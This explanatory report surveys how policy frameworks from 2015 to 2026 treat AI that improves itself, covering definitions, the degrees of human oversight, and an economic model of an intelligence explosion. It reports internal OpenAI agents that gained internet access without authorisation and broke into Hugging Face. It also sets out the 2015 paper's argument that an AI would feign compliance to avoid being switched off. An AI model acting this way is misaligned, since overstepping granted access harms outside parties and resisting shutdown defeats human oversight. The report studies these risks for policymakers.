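# How AI policy frameworks deal with AI that improves itself

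## What policy documents mean by AI that improves itself

Self-improving artificial intelligence is AI that improves its own performance or helps build systems better than itself. The idea dates back at least to the computer scientist I. J. Good in the 1960s, and it remained mainly theoretical for decades. Policy papers have warned since at least 2015 about self-optimisation, an older and broader term for algorithms that come to improve themselves. The subject became practical in 2026. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now report that AI writes most of their code and leads a growing share of their research, and governments have begun to write rules for self-improving AI.

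Those rules depend on a phrase that people use in at least two ways. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an AI system's ability to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and said that nobody had reached that point yet. By September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was writing that RSI had started to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. Three months of progress may explain some of the difference, but probably more of it comes from the definitions. The June text describes an end point, while Amodei meant a process, AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark calls the first "maximalist" RSI, where a system designs its successor by itself, and the second "prosaic" RSI, where the productivity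 of AI companies speeds up and the speed-ups compound. A law that took effect "when RSI occurs" might already apply under the prosaic definition but might never apply under the maximalist one.

Other definitions differ more widely. Among those Cunningham collected, Eliezer Yudkowsky's from 2007 describes a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden set a test based on whether AI could replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, regardless of how the AI works internally.

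### Four degrees of self-improvement

Four quite different situations fall under the phrase, and what separates them is mostly how much people still decide.

In the mildest sense, AI that improves itself is a product that keeps learning after its release. An example is an email filter that retrains itself every night on the messages its users have marked as junk. It improves without further work by the company's staff, but people chose the goal and the measure of success, and the process will only ever produce a better filter. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, mention a newer variety, systems that adapt their own harness (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions) while in use. Researchers call the more limited forms of self-improvement "bounded self-refinement". *ReSI* (2026), a paper on using self-improvement loops for safety, explains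 that a bounded system improves against a fixed external measure, whereas open-ended self-improvement can also change the measure. The email filter poses a modest difficulty for regulators, because the version in use in June differs slightly from the one that passed inspection in January.

The next case is AI that human researchers use as a tool. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the company's code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* That figure measures only who typed the code. A researcher may still have picked the problem, specified the program and decided whether the result was worth keeping. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the building of a frontier model into engineering and research, and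 code belongs to engineering. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says some observers see this kind of tool use as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see something more mundane. Dean Ball, who calls the pattern "weak recursion" in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, is closer to the second group.

In the third degree, AI carries out most of the research and people direct it. Anthropic published an experiment in 2026 in which nine instances of Claude worked for five days on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. People set the research question and the method of evaluation, and the instances proposed ideas, designed and ran experiments, evaluated the results and started again. @IT's *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは* (2026), a Japanese explainer on RSI, says the experiment falls short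 of RSI in the full sense because the instances did not redesign the architecture of a frontier model, its training objective or the system that trains it.

Several groups have tried to measure how far AI has moved from being a tool to being a researcher. Epoch AI, a research institute, split the work of a frontier developer into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Anthropic uses the same scale on its own work. At level 3, "AI collaborates", AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, "AI leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. Anthropic placed 26% of its AI research and development at level 4 in August 2026.

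A single figure for a whole company can mislead, though. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on a mathematics and search model, reports that nine core contributors rated 11 categories of their own work on a similar five-level scale. Their ratings ranged from 2, where AI executes a workflow specified by people, to 4, where it plans and iterates within objectives set by people. These are one team's self-assessments, but they show how one project can fall into the second and third degrees at the same time.

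The fourth degree is full RSI, in which an AI system builds its successor with no human involvement. The only available example is hypothetical. Hindustan Times describes a company whose current model builds a faster and more capable replacement, which then does the same, so that the human engineers have already built their last model. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, in an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), compares it to a family line in which each child creates the next. He adds that people might also ask each generation to refine the definition of "better", so descendants a few generations on could differ greatly from the original. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, find no disclosed system that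 sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

More automated work would not by itself move a company from the third degree to the fourth. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) splits the transfer into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it, and making the decisions. Decisions include direction-setting (which questions to investigate, which experiments to run) and authorisation (such as whether to start a costly training run or deploy a model). People at frontier developers still set the higher-level directions and give the consequential approvals, so AI could do 99% of the labour in a company that formally remained in the third degree.

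Staff who approve work they no longer follow have little real authority, even if they are formally in charge. For this reason, Pistillo and colleagues argue that the danger arises before full RSI. They worry mainly about loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) includes the related hypothesis that oversight becomes meaningless once human understanding falls below a critical threshold. Nobody has yet established where such a threshold would lie.

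### A loop that runs through a company

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains in a footnote that the "self" in self-improvement is purely structural, meaning that the process feeds back into itself, whatever parts it runs through. This reading is more useful than the narrower one the word suggests, in which one program rewrites its own code. Some policy organisations still lean towards the narrower reading. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, for example, is about systems "capable of self-modification and improvement".

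In practice, AI improves itself through a company's development work. Data scientists work on theory, coders turn the theory into programs, and systems engineers scale up small models for production. Others find or generate training data, and safety teams check the results. AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, take over parts of each job. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. An agent edits the data, programs and experiments that go into another model, without necessarily changing its own code. When the new model is ready, the company replaces the agent with it.

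*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, which in turn produces better AI. Computing power sets the size of that workforce, and the paper gives a rough estimate of how large it could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper counts as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million with a tenfold margin of error either way. The estimate rests on the large assumption that AI can work at expert level and needs no more computing power to run than today's systems. The workforce's dependence on computing power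 helps explain why proposals about self-improvement so often become proposals about data centres.

The loop also puts pressure on competing companies to remove people from it. Under Amdahl's law, the stages that AI doesn't speed up limit how fast the whole process can run. If people's work takes a tenth of the total time and AI cuts the rest to almost nothing, the process runs only about ten times as fast. Cutting the human share to a hundredth raises that limit to a hundred times. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

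### Software feeds back quickly, hardware slowly

AI can speed up AI progress by improving software or hardware, and software improvements can take effect much faster. They include better algorithms, better training data and more efficient ways to run a model on existing chips. If a company's AI agents find a way to run a model on half the computing power, the company can run twice as many agents almost immediately on the same machines. Hardware improvements are better chips and more of them. AI already helps to design chips, but it takes years to manufacture new ones and build data centres with the power supply to run them.

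This is why Chan and colleagues concentrate on software when they discuss an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Software improvements may still not take effect immediately, because training a frontier model can take three months or more, and researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to run their agents. Developers can avoid part of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but it is unclear how much this helps. Whether the software loop would accelerate or fade depends on the returns to research effort, which economists estimate from past progress.

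A government also gets more warning of the hardware route than of the software route. A chip factory or a new data centre is hard to hide and slow to finish, while a better training algorithm may exist only as a few files on a company's servers.

### Why rules for products miss most of it

Much technology regulation applies to products. A company that puts a product on the market has to test it, document it and report accidents. This works reasonably well for the email filter, because the thing that changes is in customers' hands. The other three degrees happen largely through internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* concludes that requirements that begin at public deployment do not address the risks of automated AI research.

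The reports that developers publish with their models have the same gap. As Pistillo and colleagues point out, they cover individual models at release, but not how the company organises its research or how much of it AI now does. Some mandatory reporting does cover what happens inside companies, but Chan and colleagues find that existing frameworks either cover companies' internal use of AI for research inadequately or don't specify what companies should measure.

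An internal system can nevertheless do harm outside the company that runs it. In July 2026 OpenAI had roughly 1,200 internal agents working on cybersecurity tests, supposedly in isolation from one another. Agents in the group coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because this happened during a test, a rule that applied only from product launch would not have covered it. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents also have insider-level access to a developer's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence the systems that the company builds next.

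### The responses, and five questions to ask of them

Policymakers have several ways to monitor or restrict what happens inside AI developers. Disclosure rules require a developer to report how much of its research AI does and how people oversee that work. In an outside audit, independent assessors examine the developer, and in the strongest version they are embedded there with access similar to an employee's. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability or acceleration at which a rule or company policy requires stronger safeguards. A waiting period bars a developer from using a new frontier model to improve its successors for a fixed time after training. A prohibition, or red line, bans a capability or behaviour regardless of its benefits. Much of the current debate uses the term "pacing", which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance so that safety work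 can keep up. Thresholds and waiting periods can both serve that purpose.

Five questions make these responses comparable, even across the decade between a policy paper of 2015 and a waiting-period proposal of November 2026:

1. Which of the four degrees do the authors mean by self-improvement?
2. Which benefits and which harms do they expect? A delay that gives safety researchers more time also postpones medical treatments.
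3. What do they require or propose, and of whom?
4. What triggers the response? It could be a product release, a measured capability, the end of a training run or an official's order.
5. How do they handle uncertainty about timing and scope? Zittrain thinks anyone with a firm timetable is "deluded or selling something", while Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, favour measures that would cost little if the risks turned out to be overblown.

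## The 2015 policy paper on AI opportunities and risks

The oldest of the eight cases is a 17-page discussion paper that a think tank published in German in November 2015. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015) urged politicians to treat the opportunities and risks of AI as a global priority, much like climate change. The six authors included Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. Eight professors, most of them in computing, endorsed the main points. An English summary, the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed in December. Effective altruists ask how people can use limited time and money to prevent the most suffering, which helps explain why the authors worry about suffering machines as well as suffering people. The foundation now labels the paper out of date and says it doesn't necessarily represent the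 foundation's current views, but doesn't specify which views have changed.

The German summary states the main forecast more strongly than the English one, which could lead politicians to prepare differently depending on which they read. The German summary says algorithms can be expected to optimise themselves more and more, up to a superhuman level. The English summary says algorithms will probably start optimising themselves to an ever greater degree and "may one day attain superhuman levels of intelligence". The German summary also calls it probable that by the end of the century AI will be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees, while the English summary calls this plausible.

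The authors don't explain the change. The English wording is closer to the body of the German paper, which claims separately that machines will probably overtake human intelligence at some point and that they might do it quickly by improving themselves. The German summary combines these claims into one.

### Three horizons and six measures

Mannino and colleagues order the issues by how soon each is likely to matter. The nearest benefits are in road traffic and medicine. They cite 1.24 million road deaths worldwide in 2010, almost all due to human error, and an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year from treatment errors in US hospitals. They thought that driverless cars were already safer than human drivers and that AI was already better than doctors at some diagnoses, so holding the technology back would also lead to deaths. Their main example of present harm is the US stock market crash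 of 2010, in which trading algorithms interacted in unforeseen ways. Major shares lost more than 90% of their value within minutes and then recovered. A similar failure among military systems would be less likely to correct itself.

The paper proposes two measures for this horizon. Measure 1 is to promote a factual public debate, so that prejudice doesn't displace the urgent safety questions. Measure 2 is to adapt the law and require manufacturers to invest more in safety and reliability and to follow principles such as predictability, transparency and resistance to manipulation.

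For the medium term, the paper focuses on work, citing a 2013 analysis which found that 47% of US jobs could probably be automated within 10 to 20 years. The authors expect average living standards to rise but warn that most people may not benefit. Measure 3 therefore recommends that governments examine whether their welfare systems could cope, and consider a basic income or a negative income tax (a state payment to people who earn less than a set amount).

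The paper's long-term part concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every respect, including scientific creativity and social skill. At best it could help solve humanity's large scientific, ecological and economic problems, and at worst it could threaten human existence, or AI systems could suffer in enormous numbers. The paper proposes public funding for research on AI safety (measure 4), international collaboration (measure 5), and review by ethics commissions, like those for animal experiments, of projects that may create machines capable of suffering (measure 6).

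Only measure 6 of the six measures mentions self-optimisation, and only in the German version. It calls for oversight of "self-optimising neuromorphic" systems, whose hardware has the same functional organisation as a brain, because such systems would probably be able to suffer. The English version omits "self-optimising". Although the summary opens by warning about algorithms that improve themselves, no measure sets a rule for controlling that process or takes effect when AI reaches a stated level of ability. Measure 6 has the clearest trigger, which is the type of research project.

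### From Good's machine to a machine nobody can switch off

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, who worked on Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought people would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

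Good's definition almost guarantees that the machine could design a better one, but whether an explosion follows depends on how much each machine improves on the one before. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability on some scale, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. The process could run forever and never gain more than 20 points in total. If the gains were 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, ability would grow without limit, at a speed that depended on how long each redesign took. Yudkowsky notes that many people have questioned Good's confidence, and he treats the economics of an intelligence explosion as an open problem.

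Mannino and colleagues cite Good for the basic idea but reach the explosion by a different route, through what an AI would have reason to do:

1. An AI with almost any final goal would benefit from the same intermediate steps. It would do better if it stayed in operation, kept its goal unchanged, gathered knowledge and resources, and became more intelligent.
2. It would therefore have a reason to improve itself, even if its makers had never intended that. Repeated self-improvement could raise its intelligence a great deal in a short time.
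3. Greater intelligence wouldn't make its goals ethical. Its makers set those goals, on purpose or by accident, and it is hard to express human values in a programming language (and hard to agree on which values to express).
4. If its goals gave no weight to the welfare of people and other sentient beings, it would harm them whenever that was useful.

The authors also answer the suggestion that people could simply unplug a superintelligent machine. They argue that a machine expecting this would behave as its makers wished until it had found a way to reduce the risk of being unplugged. Researchers might therefore have only one chance to give it ethical goals.

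The argument is about full RSI, the fourth degree of self-improvement, and considers a single hypothetical machine that raises its own intelligence. The 2015 paper leaves out companies, research staff and data centres. It also leaves out the long stage in which AI does a growing share of research under human direction, which is the stage companies now report on. A regulator who relied on the paper would have nothing to measure until the machine was already superintelligent.

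### What the survey said about timing

The chapter on superintelligence bases its timeline on a survey of the hundred most-cited AI experts. According to Mannino and colleagues, most of them think machines will probably reach human-level intelligence in the first half of this century. Most also expect superintelligence eventually, unless a global catastrophe sets technology back. The estimates vary widely. Some experts are very sure that human-level machines will exist by 2040, and a few think they never will.

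Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give the full results of a survey that matches this description. In 2012 and 2013 they questioned about 550 people in four groups, and 170 replied. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the hundred most-cited authors, 29 replied. Their median year for a 50% chance was 2050, so these 29 answers only just support the claim about the first half of the century.

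| Müller and Bostrom's results | All respondents | Most-cited authors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (median) | 2022 | 2024 |
| 50% chance (median) | 2040 | 2050 |
| 90% chance (median) | 2075 | 2070 |
| Chance of superintelligence within 2 years after that (median) | 10% | 5% |
| Chance within 30 years after that (median) | 75% | 50% |
| Chance that the long-run impact is bad or extremely bad (mean) | 31% | 21% |

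The figures for all respondents are skewed towards the views of enthusiasts. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that the largest group of respondents, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence. Mannino and colleagues avoided that problem by using only the figures for the most-cited authors.

But the paper leaves out the experts' answers that bear most directly on self-improvement. An intelligence explosion would turn a human-level machine into a superintelligent one in a short time. The most-cited authors gave this change only a 5% chance of happening within two years, and a 50% chance within 30 years. The paper relies on these experts for its dates, but they mostly didn't expect the fast version of its scenario.

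There is some reason to doubt the dates. Müller and Bostrom warn that predictions about AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead, whenever people make them, and a median of 2040 in a survey from 2012 and 2013 fits that pattern well. Mannino and colleagues allow for overconfident experts by basing the rest of their case only on the weaker claim that, even on conservative assumptions, the probability of human-level AI this century is too high to neglect.

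### Two rules for acting on weak evidence

The paper gives two rules for high-stakes decisions. Costly precautions can be worthwhile even when the risk is unlikely, if there is enough to gain or lose. When experts disagree, people should not trust their own opinion too much.

The rule about precautions is an expected-loss calculation, which multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. A precaution pays if

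reduction in probability × size of the loss > cost of the precaution.

In a hypothetical example, a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $1 trillion. A safety programme that costs $1 billion and lowers the chance to 0.9% would reduce the expected loss to $900 billion. It would save $100 billion on average, or 100 times its cost. It would break even if it lowered the chance by only 0.001 percentage points.

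The result depends less on the probability of the catastrophe than on how far the programme reduces it, which is usually the number people know least about. If the programme lowers the chance by one in a million, it saves $100 million, a tenth of its cost. A reduction of one in a thousand would make it an excellent investment, but nobody in 2015 had evidence that could distinguish between the two.

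Extremely large losses cause a different problem. The paper mentions a worst case with an astronomical number of suffering machines. If the loss is a million times larger than in the example, the same programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by only one in a hundred billion. Almost any proposal would then pass, including ones that contradict each other, so the calculation no longer helps anybody choose between them.

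A badly designed precaution can also make things worse. If it raises the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 1.1%, it adds $100 billion to the expected loss. The same calculation should include the harm from delay, such as deaths that better diagnosis would have prevented.

The rule about modesty both supports and weakens the paper's argument. While experts disagree, no one has a good basis for being certain that machines will never improve themselves to a superhuman level, so the probability shouldn't be zero. But there is no good basis for putting a precise figure into the calculation either. Together the rules make a good case for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as more safety research, but a much weaker case for expensive or permanent ones, where an error in the estimate would matter more.

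### Why the authors preferred CERN to a ban

Mannino and colleagues reject a ban on all risky AI research as unworkable. They expect it would quickly drive research into countries with lower safety standards. They also describe a race to the bottom, in which the threat of relocation alone might lead governments to weaken their standards to keep companies and laboratories. They think economic and military competition will almost certainly lead to a dangerous arms race, in which developers give up safety for speed and lower costs.

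The 2015 policy paper proposes two alternatives. Under the first, funders of AI research would require applicants to identify the safety aspects of a project and take suitable precautions, and governments would pay for research into the risks. According to the paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley was then the only organisation in the world that gave top priority to the theoretical and technical problems of AI safety. The second alternative is international research collaboration like that at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. Sharing a project would give researchers less reason to race each other.

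The relocation argument is strongest against a ban in a single country. If every important country enforced a ban, there would be nowhere to relocate, and the main difficulty would be getting them all to agree and comply. International collaboration also needs agreement, but it can start with a few willing countries, while one unwilling country can make a ban fail. This is a fair reason to prefer the CERN model. However, the paper gives very little detail about how this model would work, including who would control a powerful system that the joint laboratory built, or what would stop an outside company from moving faster.

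Some kinds of research are also harder to relocate than others. A small team with a few computers can move easily, but a frontier developer can't easily move its data centres. A government that hosts them therefore has more power over the company than the authors assumed. But this applies mainly to training and running the largest models, and much less to work on better algorithms.

### Asilomar, a German reply and a proposed charter

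In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation concerned with existential risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI. Principle 22 specifically addresses recursive self-improvement and requires that systems designed for it be "subject to strict safety and control measures". The principles are voluntary, and Principle 22 does not specify what counts as strict or who decides. Still, more than 1,000 AI researchers and developers signed the principles within six weeks.

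Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018) wrote *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* as the Federation of German Scientists' response to those principles. They describe recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI rewrites its own program code so that its next generation can make improvements that the previous one could not. They argue that at some point people could no longer follow the process, even by working together, and so could not correct it.

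Bartosch and colleagues find the wording of Principle 22 appropriate to its subject, but object that it allows research on "strong" AI, which has a general ability to learn, to continue under controls and leaves out the option of an absolute ban. They attribute this to the conference's rule that a principle needed 90% agreement to get onto the list, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted a restriction. They argue that under the European Union's precautionary principle, the 90% requirement should apply to going ahead with the technology. They want states to agree on red lines before strong AI exists, and to write binding rules that include prohibitions or moratoria where necessary.

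The paper takes seriously the concern that a ban would move AI research elsewhere. Even if a ban were enforceable, someone might ignore it to gain political power, and when one country has given up a technology, others have sometimes taken advantage. The paper answers that this cannot excuse gross negligence, and it cites biological and chemical weapons and CFCs (chemicals once common in refrigerators) as technologies that some societies or groups of states have chosen not to pursue. It concedes that societies usually did so only after the harm had occurred. This weakens the comparison, because the paper also argues that people could not correct a self-improving AI afterwards.

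The reply also shows how a survey's caveats can get lost when others cite it. Bartosch and colleagues cite 2022, 2040 and 2075 from Müller and Bostrom's survey as the optimistic, realistic and pessimistic estimates. The survey asked each respondent for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and these dates are the medians of the answers. Calling 2040 "realistic" makes it sound much more definite than an even chance.

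Metzinger took the international part of the 2015 paper to the European Parliament. His proposal for a global AI charter appeared in *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018), published by STOA, the Parliament's unit for assessing science and technology. Bartosch and colleagues adopted his demand that the EU write its own charter at once and work towards a global one. Stiftung Mercator's *Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of policy papers, also includes his fifteen recommendations for first steps towards a global charter. The Parliament's version repeats the argument about a race to the bottom. In 2015 Metzinger and his co-authors had written that successful coordination would make the race easier to avoid, but by 2018 he thought existing incentives made success "highly unlikely". If he was right, the CERN model has much the same weakness as the ban it was meant to replace. Later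 international statements have returned to the idea of prohibition.

### The objection from accountability

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that campaigns on the effects of automated decision-making, argued in 2025 that scenarios of this kind draw attention away from accountability for the systems already in use. The 2015 paper gives an example of a problem that could be neglected, an algorithm that assesses bank customers' creditworthiness and discriminates against certain groups, although nobody programmed it to. A customer refused a loan for this reason needs to know who is responsible and how to challenge the decision, and research on superintelligence doesn't help her with either.

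A difference between the paper's full text and its summary supports the objection. In the full text, Mannino and colleagues adopt four principles for building AI from Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Experts should be able to understand how a system works and predict its actions, the system should be hard to manipulate, and it should be clear who is responsible if an accident happens. Measure 2 in the summary leaves out only responsibility, so politicians who read only the summary would have missed the principle that matters most to the bank customer.

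Concern about future systems doesn't have to replace concern about present ones. The 2015 paper starts with present systems and devotes two of its six measures to them. Bartosch and colleagues go further on both. They call for red lines on strong AI, and they also criticise US software for predicting reoffending, which early evaluations found likely to discriminate by skin colour. They want state-controlled institutions to store source code and training data with public access, and they see liability for damage as a decisive tool because it affects which projects investors will fund. Records and liability rules would help the bank customer as well as an investigator trying to learn how one AI system had shaped its successor.

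The two concerns have also moved closer together since 2015. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people could ask who was liable for the damage and whether the company had lost control of its agents, and both questions were about a system already in operation.

But regulators have limited staff and money, so the objection still matters when they set priorities. It is stronger against measure 4, which funds research and requires nothing of companies, than against measure 2, which would have required manufacturers to improve the safety of systems they were already selling.

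## Three assessments of automated AI research written for governments

In 2015, Mannino and colleagues worried about a single machine that would raise its own intelligence. By 2026, the people advising governments were studying the growing share of research that AI already does inside AI companies. In January, CSET published the findings of an expert workshop on the subject. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covered it as part of a much wider review of AI's capabilities and risks. In September, Chan and colleagues devoted a paper to whether automated research could trigger an intelligence explosion.

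All three groups think AI could dramatically speed up its own development, but none is sure that it will. The September paper gives the highest estimate of how fast progress could become and proposes the strongest powers to slow it.

### Who wrote them, and on what evidence

In July 2025, CSET held a closed-door meeting of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society. It lasted a day and a half, and 14 people wrote up the findings. The private setting let company staff describe work their employers hadn't published. One employee had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Outsiders can't check anecdotes like this. CSET also cites a study in which AI tools slowed some programmers down.

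The February report is the 2026 edition of a series that began when governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared evidence base. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the series, and more than 30 people worked on this edition. AI companies, civil society groups and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on the draft, but the writers kept full discretion over the content. The report summarises existing research and makes no specific policy recommendations.

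The February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues used only evidence from before December 2025, which dates its findings on this subject more than those on most others. According to Chan and colleagues, AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

The September paper has 22 authors, including Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, as well as specialists in economics, law and philosophy. They review the literature, use a simple economic model to estimate how fast progress might become, and argue for particular policies. Several work for companies that those policies would regulate, so they know the research first-hand but also have a stake in the rules.

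The February and September documents are less independent than they look. Bengio chaired the February document and co-wrote the September one, three more people wrote for both, and Hinton was a senior adviser to the February document. Where the two agree, that is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

### What they cover, and how soon they expect it

CSET counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automated AI research, from coding assistants to full recursive self-improvement, and includes the use of AI to design better chips. Most participants expected companies to increasingly use AI in research, but they disagreed about whether progress would then speed up or level off. CSET gives no date of its own, though it notes OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

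Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold speed-up. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters (skilled generalist forecasters) gave 8%. For scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, the estimates rose to 18%.

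The February report also includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. AI's work on its own development matters most in the last scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. Bengio and colleagues consider all four plausible and find little expert consensus on which is most likely, so they say it is essential to plan for several of them.

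Chan and colleagues have a narrower subject. Their main calculation covers only software and begins when AI does all the research work. They think AI could automate most AI research within a few years, and they cite tentative extrapolations in which it can handle months-long research projects by mid-2028. Bengio and colleagues expected AI to handle only tasks lasting several days by 2030 if past trends continued.

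Much of this gap comes from the choice of trend. Both documents extrapolate the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Bengio and colleagues used a doubling time of seven months, the average since 2019. Chan and colleagues used about three months, the rate since 2024. Over two and a half years, the slower rate makes the tasks about 20 times as long and the faster rate about 1,000 times as long, so the choice of trend greatly affects how much time a government seems to have.

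### A simple model of the feedback loop

Each turn of the loop that Chan and colleagues describe will be faster than the last only if the research workforce grows fast enough to make up for good ideas becoming harder to find. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping progress steady has required much more research labour over time.

A small model shows how the two forces combine:

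pace of progress = c × L^a × A^(−b)

- A is the level of the software. If A doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI work.
- L is research labour, whether people or AI agents supply it.
- The pace is the percentage rate at which A grows, so twice the pace means that A doubles in half the time.
- The exponent a measures how much extra labour helps. If a is 1, twice the workforce doubles the pace. If a is lower, some of the extra effort goes to waste, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.
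- The exponent b measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If b is 1, each doubling of A halves the pace unless the workforce grows.
- The constant c only sets the scale.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, L depends on the software itself. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L equals A times some constant k. Putting kA in place of L gives

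pace of progress = c × k^a × A^(a − b).

The pace now depends on A alone. It rises as software improves if a is greater than b, and falls if a is smaller. The returns to research effort, r, are a divided by b, so the dividing line is r = 1. With b fixed at 1, the results look like this:

| a | r | One doubling of software multiplies the pace by | Time needed for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
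| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 29% shorter |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | the same |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 15% longer |

In each row, doubling A makes further progress twice as hard, but under full automation it also doubles the labour available. When a is 1.5, a 59% increase in labour would be enough to hold the pace steady, so progress speeds up. When a is 0.8, holding the pace steady would take a 138% increase, so progress slows down.

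If r is below 1, software would still improve after full automation. The first few doublings could come quickly, but each would take somewhat longer than the one before.

### Tenfold progress in about 18 months

Chan and colleagues take their values for r from the researchers Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, they write, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Their supplement reaches this figure in four steps:

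1. The averages across the three subfields are a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the pace by about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long.
2. At that rate, a tenfold pace needs about 8.5 doublings. The supplement rounds this up to nine.
3. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months, so the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth only about two weeks.
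4. The nine doublings add up to about 17 months. After that, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The answer is very sensitive to r. With b = 1 and r = 1.9, the same method shows the pace rising tenfold in about nine months. With r = 1.2, the tenfold rise takes more than two and a half years, and software has to become about 100,000 times better along the way. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve past its physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are, so with r = 1.2 the loop might reach them before the pace rises tenfold.

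The estimates of r are rough. Their 90% credible intervals, which probably contain the true values, run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values at which the loop would fade.

The link between L and A is clear enough when a software improvement lets a company run more copies of a model. But the existing estimates measure how cheaply a company can train a model to a given level, and cheaper training produces a more capable model, not more copies. In their supplement, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce still grows in proportion, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

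The historical data may also make r look too high. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, and some apparent software progress depended on that growth. The transformer, the design behind most current models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power and fairly small ones with little. If companies kept improving their software but added few new chips, returns could be lower.

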